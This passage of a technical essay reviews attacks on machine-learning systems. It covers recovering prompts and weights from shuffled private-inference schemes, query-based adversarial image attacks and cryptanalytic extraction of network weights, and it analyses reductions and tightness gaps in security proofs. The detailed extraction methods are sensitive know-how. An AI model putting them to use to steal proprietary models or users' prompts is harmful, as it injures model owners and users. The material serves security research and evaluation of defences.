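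Adding a little random noise to the token vectors before shuffling cut the overlap between recovered and original text to 7 per cent, with no measurable loss in the model's performance. The researchers who tested this defence warn that extensions of the attack might still succeed. In *Hidden No More* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues report that their attack remains effective against various noise-based defences, and they propose a replacement scheme, Cascade, that divides the prompt's tokens among several parties. They report that Cascade withstands their own attack and earlier ones, but these tests don't show whether it would withstand attacks that nobody has tried.

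### Recovering the weights

Shuffling can also hide a model from its users. In the SAFHIRE scheme, the client sends encrypted numbers, and the server applies a layer of the network to them without decrypting them. The client decrypts the result, performs a simple step that is slow under encryption, and sends the numbers back for the next layer. A client who saw each layer's results in order could work out the weights, so the server shuffles the results before sending them.

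*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that this fails. A layer computes $Wx + b$, where $x$ is a list of $d$ inputs, $W$ is a table of weights with $d$ columns, and $b$ is a list of constants. The client first sends all zeros and gets back $b$, shuffled. It then sends a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, gets back the first column of $W$ plus $b$, also shuffled, and does the same for every other column. Encryption adds noise to the answers, but the client can remove it by rounding, because the answers decrypt correctly only if the noise is less than half the gap between permitted values. The client then sorts each answer, which removes the effect of the shuffling. After $d + 1$ queries it has the exact sorted entries of $b$ and of every column plus $b$. The paper also proves that, even when $b$ is zero, no method can recover the sorted columns of every possible layer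 with fewer than $d$ queries.

Kim and Lee ran the attack on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using the encryption software that SAFHIRE is built on. The classifier's widest layers have 576 inputs and 64 outputs. The outputs have $64!$ possible orders, about $10^{89}$, but the attack takes 577 queries for each of these layers. Attacking all 21 layers took 5,712 queries and recovered the sorted columns with no errors, even when the server chose a new permutation for every query.

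Sorted columns show which weights each column contains but not which row each weight belongs to. They were still enough to tell apart 20 separately trained copies of the network. When the server keeps one permutation for a whole session, as SAFHIRE does, a client can recover more than the theorem shows. If it skips the sorting and subtracts the answer to the all-zero query from each of the other answers, it gets the whole table of weights, with only the order of the rows and columns unknown.

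The theorem has three conditions: the client sees shuffled layer outputs, the noise stays within the bound on a known grid of values, and the client may send any input. Of the schemes Kim and Lee examined, only SAFHIRE meets all three. Fission, another private-inference scheme, never shows the client a shuffled layer output, and STIP and Centaur show clients only the final result. Kim and Lee exclude PermLLM because, by their account, it shuffles the order of tokens but not the entries within each vector, but Zheng and colleagues describe shuffling both. The exclusion may still be right, because PermLLM assumes that users follow the protocol, which prevents them from feeding arbitrary vectors into a layer.

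| Scheme | Who sees shuffled values | Prompt recovery (Thomas and colleagues) | Weight recovery (Kim and Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PermLLM | User | Said to apply, but the user already knows the prompt | Not covered |
| STIP | Server | Applies | Not covered |
| Centaur | Server | Applies, except to models like BERT | Not covered |
| SAFHIRE | Client | Not examined | Applies |

SAFHIRE's designers had suggested adding more noise as a countermeasure. Kim and Lee found that at 100 times the permitted level they could still identify all 20 networks. At 1,000 times they identified only one, but the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 82 to 59 per cent. Other repairs remove one of the theorem's conditions. For example, the server could demand proof that each input is well formed, or do the whole computation under encryption, which brings back much of the overhead that shuffling was supposed to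 avoid.

### Changing an image one block at a time

As another example, suppose an attacker on an image classifier shifts every number in an image by a small fixed amount, either up or down. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so there are $2^{268203}$ possible changes. If the classifier returns a score for the correct label, and each number affects this score independently of the others, the attacker can start with every number lowered, test the effect of raising each one at a time, and find the combination that lowers the score most after 268,204 queries.

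Real classifiers are not that simple, but a weaker property can be enough. Let $F(S)$ measure how much damage the attacker does by raising the numbers in the set $S$ and lowering the rest. $F$ is submodular if returns diminish, meaning that for any set $S$ inside a larger set $T$, and any $i$ outside $T$,

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \ge F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T).$$

Greedy search repeatedly makes whichever single change helps most. If $F$ is submodular and never decreases when a change is added, and the number of changes is capped, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

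In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) argued that the attacker's objective is approximately submodular. They searched greedily over large square blocks of pixels, then split the blocks into smaller ones. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, they fooled a standard classifier on nearly all the images they tried. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2020) needed fewer queries by changing squares at random positions and keeping the changes that helped. Nobody has proved that either method works on every classifier, but one working method is enough to refute a claim that attacking the classifiers they tested takes $2^d$ queries.

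### Ruling out shortcuts

A claim based on the number of candidates needs a proof that the structure of the search space gives the attacker no shortcut. The proof for the secret trigger rules out a shortcut because every wrong string produces the same "no", however close it is to the right one. The shuffling schemes came with no such proof.

To look for shortcuts that avoid searching the whole space, readers can check whether the disguise leaves anything about the secret unchanged, as shuffling leaves the set of entries unchanged. They can also check whether an attacker can test part of a candidate before completing the rest, as Thomas and colleagues do with the first token of a prompt. Finding neither is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, since there may be one nobody has thought of. If designers cannot rule out shortcuts directly, they can try to prove that any shortcut would also solve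 a problem that experts have long failed to solve quickly.

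## The cost model: what counts as work

An attack uses queries to the model, computation, memory, time and money, but a complexity claim usually bounds only one of these. Sending a query takes at least one computing step, so a lower bound on queries is also a lower bound on steps. However, an attack that needs few queries may still need many steps. For several years, attacks that copy a neural network's weights from its answers needed only a few million queries but more computation than anyone could ever do.

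### Copying a network from its answers

Many companies keep their models' weights secret and show customers only the answers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher, which an attacker tries to work out by choosing inputs and studying outputs. The paper assumes the attacker knows the number and size of the network's layers, can submit any input, and sees the exact numerical output.

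The attack works on ReLU networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore consists of flat pieces, with a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off.

A network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and one neuron might output $3 \times \max(0, 2x - y)$. Where $2x$ is greater than $y$, the output rises by 6 for each unit of $x$ and falls by 3 for each unit of $y$. Elsewhere it is zero. The boundary between these two regions is the crease. The attacker finds it by moving along a line and repeatedly halving the stretch in which the slope changes. Subtracting the slopes on the two sides gives (6, −3) or (−6, 3), so the weight on $x$ is −2 times the weight on $y$. In a larger network, the other neurons contribute equally on both sides and cancel out. The scale of the weights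 doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output and attack the second layer in a similar way.

The sign does matter, and in a larger network the attacker can't read it from the crease. Since $\max(0, z) = z + \max(0, -z)$, a neuron and its mirror image differ only by $z$, which has no crease and could come from elsewhere in the network. This leaves one unknown bit per neuron. If the layers shrink fast enough from input to output, the attacker can determine the signs one at a time. If they don't, the attack by Carlini and colleagues tries all $2^n$ combinations of signs in a layer of $n$ neurons. It tests them all against the same collected inputs, so it needs only a linear number of queries but exponential computing time.

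Their largest target had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters (weights and constants). They copied it with about 3 million queries in under an hour, and the copy's output was correct to about seven decimal places. That network was narrow enough to avoid the exponential search. A typical layer of 256 neurons would have required trying $2^{256}$ combinations, or about $10^{77}$, which would take about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years at $10^{18}$ combinations a second. Counting only queries would make this wider network look easy to copy, even though the computing time makes copying it look impossible.

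### A faster way to find the signs

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine each sign separately. The attacker starts at a crease and makes two small changes to the input, in opposite directions, chosen to affect the target neuron more than its neighbours. An active neuron passes the change on, while an inactive one blocks it, so the larger change in the output usually marks the active side. Other neurons sometimes hide the effect, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 points and takes a majority vote. At three queries per point, this takes 600 queries per neuron and 153,600 for a layer of 256 neurons. The number of queries and the computing time are both polynomial.

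They tried this, with a separate method for the last hidden layer, on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a computer with 256 processor cores.

$2^{256}$ was only an upper bound on the work required, based on the best method known in 2020. A developer who treated it as a guarantee would have been wrong within four years.

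However, the 32 minutes cover only part of an attack. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had every neuron's weights up to sign, and they assumed unlimited-precision arithmetic in their analysis. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier attacks could barely recover those weights for the first three layers of networks of similar width. The paper corrects several faults in the earlier method, consistently recovers at least eight layers, and presents the result as the first complete polynomial-time attack. The exponential step had been eliminated in 2023, but recovering the weights still didn't work at the depth of the demonstration network.

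### When the attacker sees only the label

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues suggested defending against their attack by returning only the label, such as "dog" or "cat", without any numbers. This would stop the attack because the attacker could no longer measure slopes. But the attacker can still find the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this surface is made of flat pieces and can bend where a neuron switches on or off.

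*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) used these boundaries to copy networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours on one core. The parameter count overstates the attack's power, because its computing time is exponential in the number of neurons. Its targets had at most four neurons, according to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024). A single neuron with thousands of inputs has thousands of parameters.

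Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented an attack that needs polynomially many queries and polynomial time. To find a neuron's sign, the attacker walks along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That distance tends to be shorter on the neuron's active side. The target network had 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours, and finding the signs took about 8.5 more.

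These times also leave out parts of the attack, as the paper acknowledges. The program attacked each layer as if it had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. It calculated the direction of the boundary from the network's own weights, but a real attacker would have to estimate that direction with queries. The 16 hours also exclude sorting about a million bends by the neuron that caused them. Comparing every pair requires about $10^{12}$ comparisons, which is polynomial but would take weeks if done naively.

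Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, questioned a less visible condition, that the attack can find points where each neuron switches. It fails if a neuron is practically always on. They trained 20-layer networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and measured how often each neuron switched on random inputs. For the neurons that switched least, the probability of switching fell exponentially with depth. If a neuron is off for only one input in a billion, an attacker needs about a billion random inputs to see it off once. Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm because it contributes nothing, but missing one that is always on causes errors in later layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had mentioned always-on neurons but found none in their trained networks.

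This is good evidence that the 2024 attack is not polynomial for all deep networks, but it comes from two datasets and one training recipe, and it does not prove that every attack on such networks takes exponentially many queries. The same paper offers a way round the problem, which is to work out the effect of an always-on neuron from the layer after it, so the exponential growth was again a property of a particular method.

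In September 2026 the same researchers reported a complete label-only attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). The attack finds the signs without any extra queries. On a neuron's active side, its weights help set the direction of the decision boundary, so a statistical comparison of the directions on the two sides of a bend usually reveals the sign. The target networks had 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, which made them much smaller than the 2024 network. The researchers recovered every neuron except those active for at most 1 per cent of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. Those inputs were noise, so the figures don't show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures.

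The attack took about 5.3 billion queries (390,000 per parameter) for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion (7.5 million per parameter) for each with six. The largest network in the 2020 paper took about 30 queries per parameter. The newer targets were deeper, so hiding the numerical output doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, the suggested defence seems to make copying take many more queries without making it impossible.

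All these attackers know the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Keeping the architecture secret may not help much. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used only a few additional queries to recover the exact architecture of every convolutional network they tested. Such networks are common in image recognition.

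### From evaluations to hours, money and memory

Converting a number of evaluations into time and money requires a speed and a price. Suppose a web service answers 1,000 queries a second and charges $1 per million. At that speed, 5.3 billion queries take 5.3 million seconds, or about two months, and cost $5,300. Suppose instead that the attacker has the model on their own machine, in a form that hides the weights, and can run it 10 million times a second. If the machine costs $2 an hour, the same queries take about nine minutes and cost about 30 cents.

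| Target | Evaluations | Web service | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 2 months, $5,300 | 9 minutes, $0.30 |
| Six hidden layers | 106 billion | 3.3 years, $106,000 | 3 hours, $6 |

These prices and speeds are assumptions, but they show how much the setting matters. The table covers only the evaluations. Ito and colleagues report that recovering the weights up to sign took a further 25 seconds to 66 minutes of computing. They give no time for collecting the queries, which would be by far the slowest part of an attack on the web service.

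The amount of computation per evaluation also depends on the model, so two attacks with the same number of evaluations can require very different amounts of computation. A fully connected network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the six-layer target needs about 28,000 operations for each answer. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations for each token, or seven million times as many.

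Memory can also limit an attack, though attackers can often save memory by doing more computation. Ito and colleagues collected 400,000 bends for each six-layer network. A bend can be described by a point and the directions of the boundary on either side of it, which takes three lists of 784 numbers. At eight bytes a number, all the bends for one network fit in 7.5 gigabytes. The recovery step uses a longer description that replaces the two directions with 782 lists of 784 numbers. Storing every bend that way would take about 2 terabytes. An attacker short of memory can store the short descriptions and calculate each long one when it is needed.

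### Parallel work

A computer with 256 cores that runs for 32 minutes does about 137 core-hours of work. A single core would need almost six days to do the same work, and the attack would cost the same on either machine if the price per core-hour were the same. Adding machines shortens an attack without reducing the total work, so an estimate in years means little without the number of machines the attacker has.

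The attacker can work on many neurons in a layer at the same time, but must finish that layer before starting the next, so adding machines eventually stops saving time. Collecting queries is easier to divide, because searches for different bends can run in parallel. With 1,000 connections to the web service, each as fast as the original one, the 3.3 years in the table become about 29 hours, but the bill is still $106,000.

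### The cost of a success

An attack that usually fails can still be cheap. If each try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the attacker needs $1/p$ tries on average and pays an average of $c/p$ per success. At one cent a try and a one in a thousand chance of success, that is 1,000 tries and $10. An attacker who makes up to 1,000 tries has a 63 per cent chance of success, and raising that to 99 per cent takes up to about 4,600 tries, or $46.

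This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. In the sign tests, one vote doesn't show whether it is right, so the attacker has to collect enough votes for a reliable majority. If each vote is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta$, then

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

votes are enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority below $\alpha$. For a 1 per cent chance of error, that is about 100 votes if each is right 65 per cent of the time, and about 920 if each is right 55 per cent of the time. Cutting the advantage to a third makes the attack nine times as expensive.

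The tries also have to be independent. Suppose a $1 attack works on one in a thousand separately trained models and always fails on the rest. Repeating it on a model where it failed is useless, but an attacker who doesn't care which model they break can try it on many, and pays about $1,000 per success. A theorem could correctly state that any attack with at least an even chance against a randomly chosen model costs a million dollars, and still not rule out this attack.

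### One search, many targets

When every user runs the same model, an attacker can use the result of one successful search against all of them. If finding an input that defeats a safeguard costs $1 million and the model runs on a million devices, the attacker spends $1 per device on the search, plus the cost of sending the input to each one. A defender who compares the cost of an attack with the value of a single device will therefore underestimate the attacker's incentive.

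Giving each copy its own secret prevents this, but an attacker may still save work by searching for all the secrets at once. Suppose a million models each have a different random five-token trigger, and each stores a fingerprint of its trigger, made with the same public function. An attacker who has obtained the fingerprints can compute the fingerprint of one guess and look it up in the list. With $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible triggers, the first match comes after about $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ guesses on average. At a billion guesses a second, that takes about 13 months, ignoring the time for lookups. Finding the trigger of one particular model would take about 530,000 years. Developers can prevent this shortcut by mixing a different random value into each fingerprint, so that the attacker has to compute a separate fingerprint of each guess for every model.

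## How a reduction transfers hardness to an attack

Designers who can't rule out every shortcut directly can try a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack into a solution to a problem that experts believe is hard. Suppose the hard problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. The designer describes a quick way to turn any 3-SAT formula into a model that can be attacked exactly when the formula has a solution. Anyone with a fast attack could then solve 3-SAT quickly by translating the formula, running the attack and reporting whether it succeeded. So if 3-SAT can't be solved quickly, the attack can't be fast either.

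The translation has to run from the hard problem to the attack. A designer who instead shows how to turn every attack into a 3-SAT formula proves only that the attack is no harder than 3-SAT. An attacker could use a 3-SAT solver, but a much faster method may exist. For example, the question "Does this list of 1,000 numbers contain a 7?" can be turned into a 3-SAT formula, but looking through the list takes at most 1,000 steps. So a paper's claim that an attack "can be expressed as an NP-hard problem" gives only an upper bound on the attack's difficulty.

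### From a formula to a network

The attack in this example searches for an input that makes a neural network produce a chosen output. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) study this as the reachability problem, which is to decide whether a given network maps at least one permitted input to a permitted output, under given conditions on both. The solver gets all the weights, so a proof that the problem is hard also applies to white-box attackers.

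Take a formula with two conditions, or clauses:

> (*x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*)

The network has one input for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. It is made of small pieces called gadgets, which are built from ReLU neurons. These neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$.

A literal is a variable or its negation. The gadget for *x* outputs *x* unchanged, and the gadget for "not *x*" computes $1 - x$, which swaps 0 and 1.

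The gadget for a clause with literals $a$, $b$ and $c$ computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$. If all three literals are 0, this is $1 - 1 = 0$. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause gets 1. For the two clauses above, this works out to

$$c_1 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - x - y), \qquad c_2 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - z - 1).$$

The "and" gadget adds the values of the two clauses. Each value is at most 1, so the sum $s = c_1 + c_2$ is 2 only if both values are 1.

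This would be enough if every input had to be 0 or 1, but a network accepts any number. If all three inputs are ½, every literal is ½, whether negated or not, so the literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause gets 1. The same happens for any 3-SAT formula, including those with no solution. The network therefore needs a gadget that checks each input:

$$\mathrm{bool}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

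The first two terms add up to the distance between $x$ and ½, so the result is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. The question is then whether any input makes $s$ equal 2 and all three checks equal 0.

| *x*, *y*, *z* | First clause | Second clause | Total *s* | Each check | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
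| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 | −½ | No |

Every solution of the formula gives an accepted input. Conversely, every accepted input consists of zeros and ones that satisfy both clauses, so it is a solution. The reduction needs both directions. Without the second, the network might accept an input even though the formula had no solution, and a successful attack would not show that a solution exists.

The same construction works for any number of variables and clauses, and it takes polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange also merge the gadgets into a network with one hidden layer and one output. A formula with $n$ variables and $k$ clauses needs $2n + k$ ReLU neurons, so 100 variables and 400 clauses need 600. They show that reachability remains NP-hard even if every weight and constant in the network is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

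### Gaps in the 2017 proof

The construction comes from Katz and colleagues (2017), who used it to argue that reachability is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in both halves of the proof.

One gap was in the gadget that checks the inputs. The original version computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$ for a small number $\varepsilon$. According to Katz and colleagues, for $x$ between 0 and 1 the result would lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only if $x$ was within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. But $x = 2\varepsilon$ gives exactly 0, and Sälzer and Lange point out that every $x$ between 0 and 1 passes the test. The original network therefore accepts an input of all halves whether or not the formula has a solution, so the reduction as written did not show that reachability is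 hard.

The other gap was in the proof that reachability belongs to NP. Membership in NP requires a witness, meaning a solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues proposed using the input itself as the witness, since an algorithm can run the network on it and check the output. But the inputs are real numbers, which can have any number of digits, and an algorithm can't read an exponentially long number in polynomial time. The proof didn't show that a short witness exists.

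For some kinds of network, the only inputs that satisfy the output conditions may contain extremely long numbers. Suppose a network could square numbers, and its output conditions required the first of its 100 inputs to be 2 and each later input to be the square of the one before. The last input would have about $2^{99}$ binary digits. ReLU networks can't square their inputs, but a proof still has to show that they never need such long numbers.

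In 2021, Sälzer and Lange avoided the problem by choosing a different witness, a list with one bit per ReLU neuron that records whether the neuron is on or off. Once the list is fixed, every neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so the network is linear. Finding a suitable input then means solving a set of linear equations and inequalities, which takes polynomial time. Their 2022 version also gives the missing bound. If such a system has a solution and all its coefficients are fractions, it has a solution whose length is polynomial in the size of the system, so the input that Katz and colleagues proposed works as a witness after all.

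The new witness also gives an upper bound on the difficulty. A network with 20 ReLU neurons has $2^{20}$ (about a million) on-off patterns, so an attacker can solve a linear system for each one. The number of patterns doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has.

For security, a defender needs the lower bound, which the faulty gadget undermined, but could do without membership in NP, which only limits how hard the attack can be. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget in a longer version of their paper but left the gap in the membership proof open. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt that reachability is NP-complete, and they were right. Even so, the faulty proof was in print for years, although a few lines of arithmetic were enough to expose the fault in the gadget.

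### Why a robust network may be harder to find than an attack

Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a small change to an input can alter a ReLU network's label is NP-complete. The defender's problem is to find weights that make the network give the same label for every permitted change to an input. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$, even if the network has to withstand changes to only one input.

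The attacker's problem is to decide whether some permitted change to an input works, and running the network once is enough to check a proposed change. The defender's problem is to decide whether some set of weights withstands every permitted change. Checking a proposed set of weights means ruling out all of those changes, which is as hard as deciding whether an attack exists. Problems of the defender's form belong to $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that includes all of NP.

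The result assumes that all inputs have the same limited number of bits and that different inputs are at least some minimum distance apart, as in ordinary image files. These assumptions also avoid the problem of long witnesses. A polynomial-time test determines which weights the defender may use. (As printed, the definition requires robustness only *if* the weights pass this test, so any weights that fail it would count as a solution. The intended condition must be that the weights pass *and* are robust.) The claim that defence is strictly harder than attack also depends on the unproved conjecture that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes starting with P, NP and $\Sigma_2^P$, does not collapse. Like the NP-completeness result, this result concerns only the worst case.

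The theorem is weak evidence for Marro and Lombardi's suggestion that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. Attacks are NP-hard, so they would be slow too if worst-case hardness were a good guide to practice. But in the paper's own experiments on small image classifiers, a pool of seven quick attacks found changes on average only 2 to 5 per cent larger than the smallest change that would fool the classifier.

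Counter-Attack, a defence that runs its own attack on each incoming input, reverses the asymmetry. If the internal attack is exact, the attacker faces a $\Sigma_2^P$-hard problem, but the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

### How much hardness survives

A correct reduction can still lose most of the original problem's hardness. Suppose a problem needs $2^n$ steps on instances of size $n$, and the reduction turns each instance into a network of size $m = n^2$. The attack then needs about $2^n$ steps, ignoring the time for the translation, but this is only $2^{\sqrt{m}}$ in terms of the network's size. For a network of size 10,000, that is $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$. If the reduction produced networks of size $n^4$, the guarantee for a network of that size would be only $2^{10}$ steps, about a thousand. Both reductions take polynomial time, so either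 is good enough to prove NP-hardness.

The 3-SAT construction shows how such a square can arise. With four clauses per variable, the merged version has $6n$ neurons, each with a possible connection to all $n$ inputs. The full table of hidden-layer weights therefore has $6n^2$ entries, of which only $14n$ are non-zero. If size means the number of non-zero weights, the exponent shrinks only by a constant factor, but if it means the number of entries in the full table, the exponent grows with the square root of the size.

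Tightness describes how little work and success probability a reduction loses. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) define the loss as a ratio. Suppose an attack takes time $T$ and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, and the reduction uses it to solve the hard problem in time $T'$ with probability $\varepsilon'$. The tightness gap is

$$\frac{T'\,\varepsilon}{T\,\varepsilon'}.$$

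If the reduction has to run the attack $2^{40}$ times and succeeds whenever the attack does, the gap is $2^{40}$. If the hard problem takes $2^{128}$ steps, the reduction then shows only that the attack takes at least $2^{88}$. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, $2^{128}$ steps take about 11 trillion years and $2^{88}$ take about ten years.

Lost probability counts the same way. Suppose a million people use a scheme and the attacker may break into any one account. The reduction can place its hard problem in one account chosen at random, but it succeeds only if the attacker picks that account, so the gap is a factor of a million. Sometimes such a gap reflects a real weakness. Koblitz and Menezes describe schemes for detecting altered messages in which the gap equals the number of users, and an attack on all the users at once is faster by that factor than the best general attack on one user.

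A gap may also come only from the method of proof. Koblitz and Menezes list other possibilities: somebody may find a tighter proof, a tight proof may need stronger assumptions, or there may be no tight proof but still a convincing informal argument that the scheme is safe. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these applies.

Asymptotic notation can hide the gap completely. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a large number $N$. A theorem showed that it is safe to take $O(\log \log N)$ bits from each squaring. This expression leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give a safe number of bits for a particular $N$. Some people still concluded that they could safely take nine bits when $N$ has 768 bits, because $\log_2 768$ is about 9.6. When Koblitz and Menezes put these numbers into one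 of the best available concrete theorems, the limit on the attacker's running time was a huge negative number, so the theorem guaranteed no security against any real attacker.

### The lattice reduction and its gap of 2<sup>504</sup>

The most disputed example concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on a problem called learning with errors. The solver receives many linear equations in a secret list of numbers, each with a small random error in its answer, and must find the secret or at least distinguish the equations from random ones.

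Regev proved that anyone who can solve randomly chosen instances of learning with errors can use a quantum computer to solve even the hardest instances of an older problem. The older problem is to find a set of short vectors that generates a lattice, with the longest at most $\gamma$ times as long as it has to be. Supporters of lattice cryptography present Regev's reduction as an advantage over rival schemes.

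In *Another look at tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) calculated the gap for one reasonable choice of parameters, which Koblitz and Menezes report as $2^{504}$. The theorem would turn an algorithm that solves learning with errors in time $T$ into a quantum algorithm that solves the lattice problem in time $2^{504}\,T$. So even if the lattice problem took $2^{500}$ steps, the theorem would guarantee only that learning with errors takes at least a sixteenth of a step.

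Koblitz and Menezes have two further objections. The lattice problem is NP-hard for small $\gamma$ and easy for very large $\gamma$, but researchers have not seriously studied its difficulty for the values the theorem needs. There are further gaps between learning with errors and the encryption schemes built on it.

The calculation shows that the theorem gives no numerical guarantee at those parameters. It is not an attack, and it does not show that learning with errors is easy. Designers usually set their parameters by how much computation the best known attacks need, not by the reduction. Parameters large enough for the reduction to guarantee security would make the system much bigger than those in use.

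The signature scheme MQDSS shows what can go wrong when a proof is only asymptotic. Its designers proved that forging a signature is hard if a certain problem about quadratic equations is hard, and they acknowledged that the proof didn't establish security for any specific choice of parameters. They chose parameters based on how many steps the fastest known attacks on the equations take, aiming for $2^{128}$. In August 2019, Kales and Zaverucha published an attack that forges signatures in $2^{95}$ steps, about nine billion times fewer. The attack still takes exponential time, so it doesn't contradict the proof.

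### Goldreich's reply

Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, had already answered an earlier article by Koblitz and Menezes, arguing in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that they misunderstand what the theory is for. He argues that designers can't foresee what an attacker will do, so they can't rely on intuition about how a system normally behaves. They need exact definitions of security, and proofs that a system meets them under simple assumptions. A simple assumption, such as that some function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, is much easier to judge than a claim about a whole encryption system. When someone breaks a system that was proved secure, Goldreich often blames the definition, because the proof established the wrong property.

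The two sides disagree less about tightness than their tone suggests. Goldreich calls polynomial time a convenient convention and says it is a mistake to equate the theory with it. Goldreich considers a fuller treatment, which would state the exact resources and the overhead of each reduction, important for theory as well as practice, and concedes that most textbooks give the wrong impression. The essay predates the $2^{504}$ calculation and so does not respond to it, but by the essay's own standard somebody should have done that calculation.

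Koblitz and Menezes write that proofs impose discipline on designers and rule out whole categories of attack. But they object to terms such as "provable security", which practitioners may take as a promise about the deployed system.

Goldreich is right that a loose reduction can give evidence that a design has no basic flaw, which a list of failed attacks can't provide. Regev's theorem, for example, rules out a polynomial-time attack on learning with errors unless the lattice problem also has a polynomial-time quantum solution. But Koblitz and Menezes are right that a loose reduction can't justify a particular key size. Anyone who cites a reduction to support a claim about how many steps an attack needs has to calculate how loose the reduction is.

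### Failures between the assumption and the construction

Tightness matters only if the reduction is correct and applies to the system that people use. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, describes a search for cases where those conditions fail. AI agents proposed, tested and refined attacks on published cryptographic constructions, and a researcher then judged the evidence. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. In each case, the underlying problem could still be hard, but the construction did not inherit its hardness.

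One of the eight was a commitment scheme, in which the sender fixes a message without revealing it and should later be able to open the commitment only to that message. Olejnik, who worked with Naskrecki, explains in *AI grinding* that the check on an opening uses a multiplier that the rules allow to be zero. When the multiplier is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0, so the sender can open the commitment to any message. The 2017 network had the same kind of fault, since its check also accepted values that the proof needed it to reject.

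In another case, a voting protocol was supposed to let voters produce fake receipts, so that nobody could force them to prove how they had voted. But the fake receipts differed statistically from real ones at every permitted parameter setting, so a coercer could tell them apart. A third construction relied on a problem of degree 63, which the researchers split into seven problems of degree nine. If the work doubled with each degree, the split would reduce it from about $9 \times 10^{18}$ steps to 3,584.

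Naskrecki identifies two recurring faults. The first is that a public calculation or the input encoding removes or reveals something the construction must hide. For example, if an encoding joins numbers without marking where each one ends, 1 and 23 produce the same string as 12 and 3. The second is that the proof or the choice of parameters uses a different probability distribution from the one claimed.

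Olejnik gives an example that involves both. A scheme for computing on encrypted data hides its secret key behind random noise, and its designers claimed a reduction from a standard lattice problem. The reduction did not preserve the distribution of the noise. For a family of distributions that the stated conditions allowed, the noise disappeared, and anyone could usually calculate the secret key from the public key. A journal published the paper in August 2026, and Olejnik found the fault that month, on the first day of examining it.

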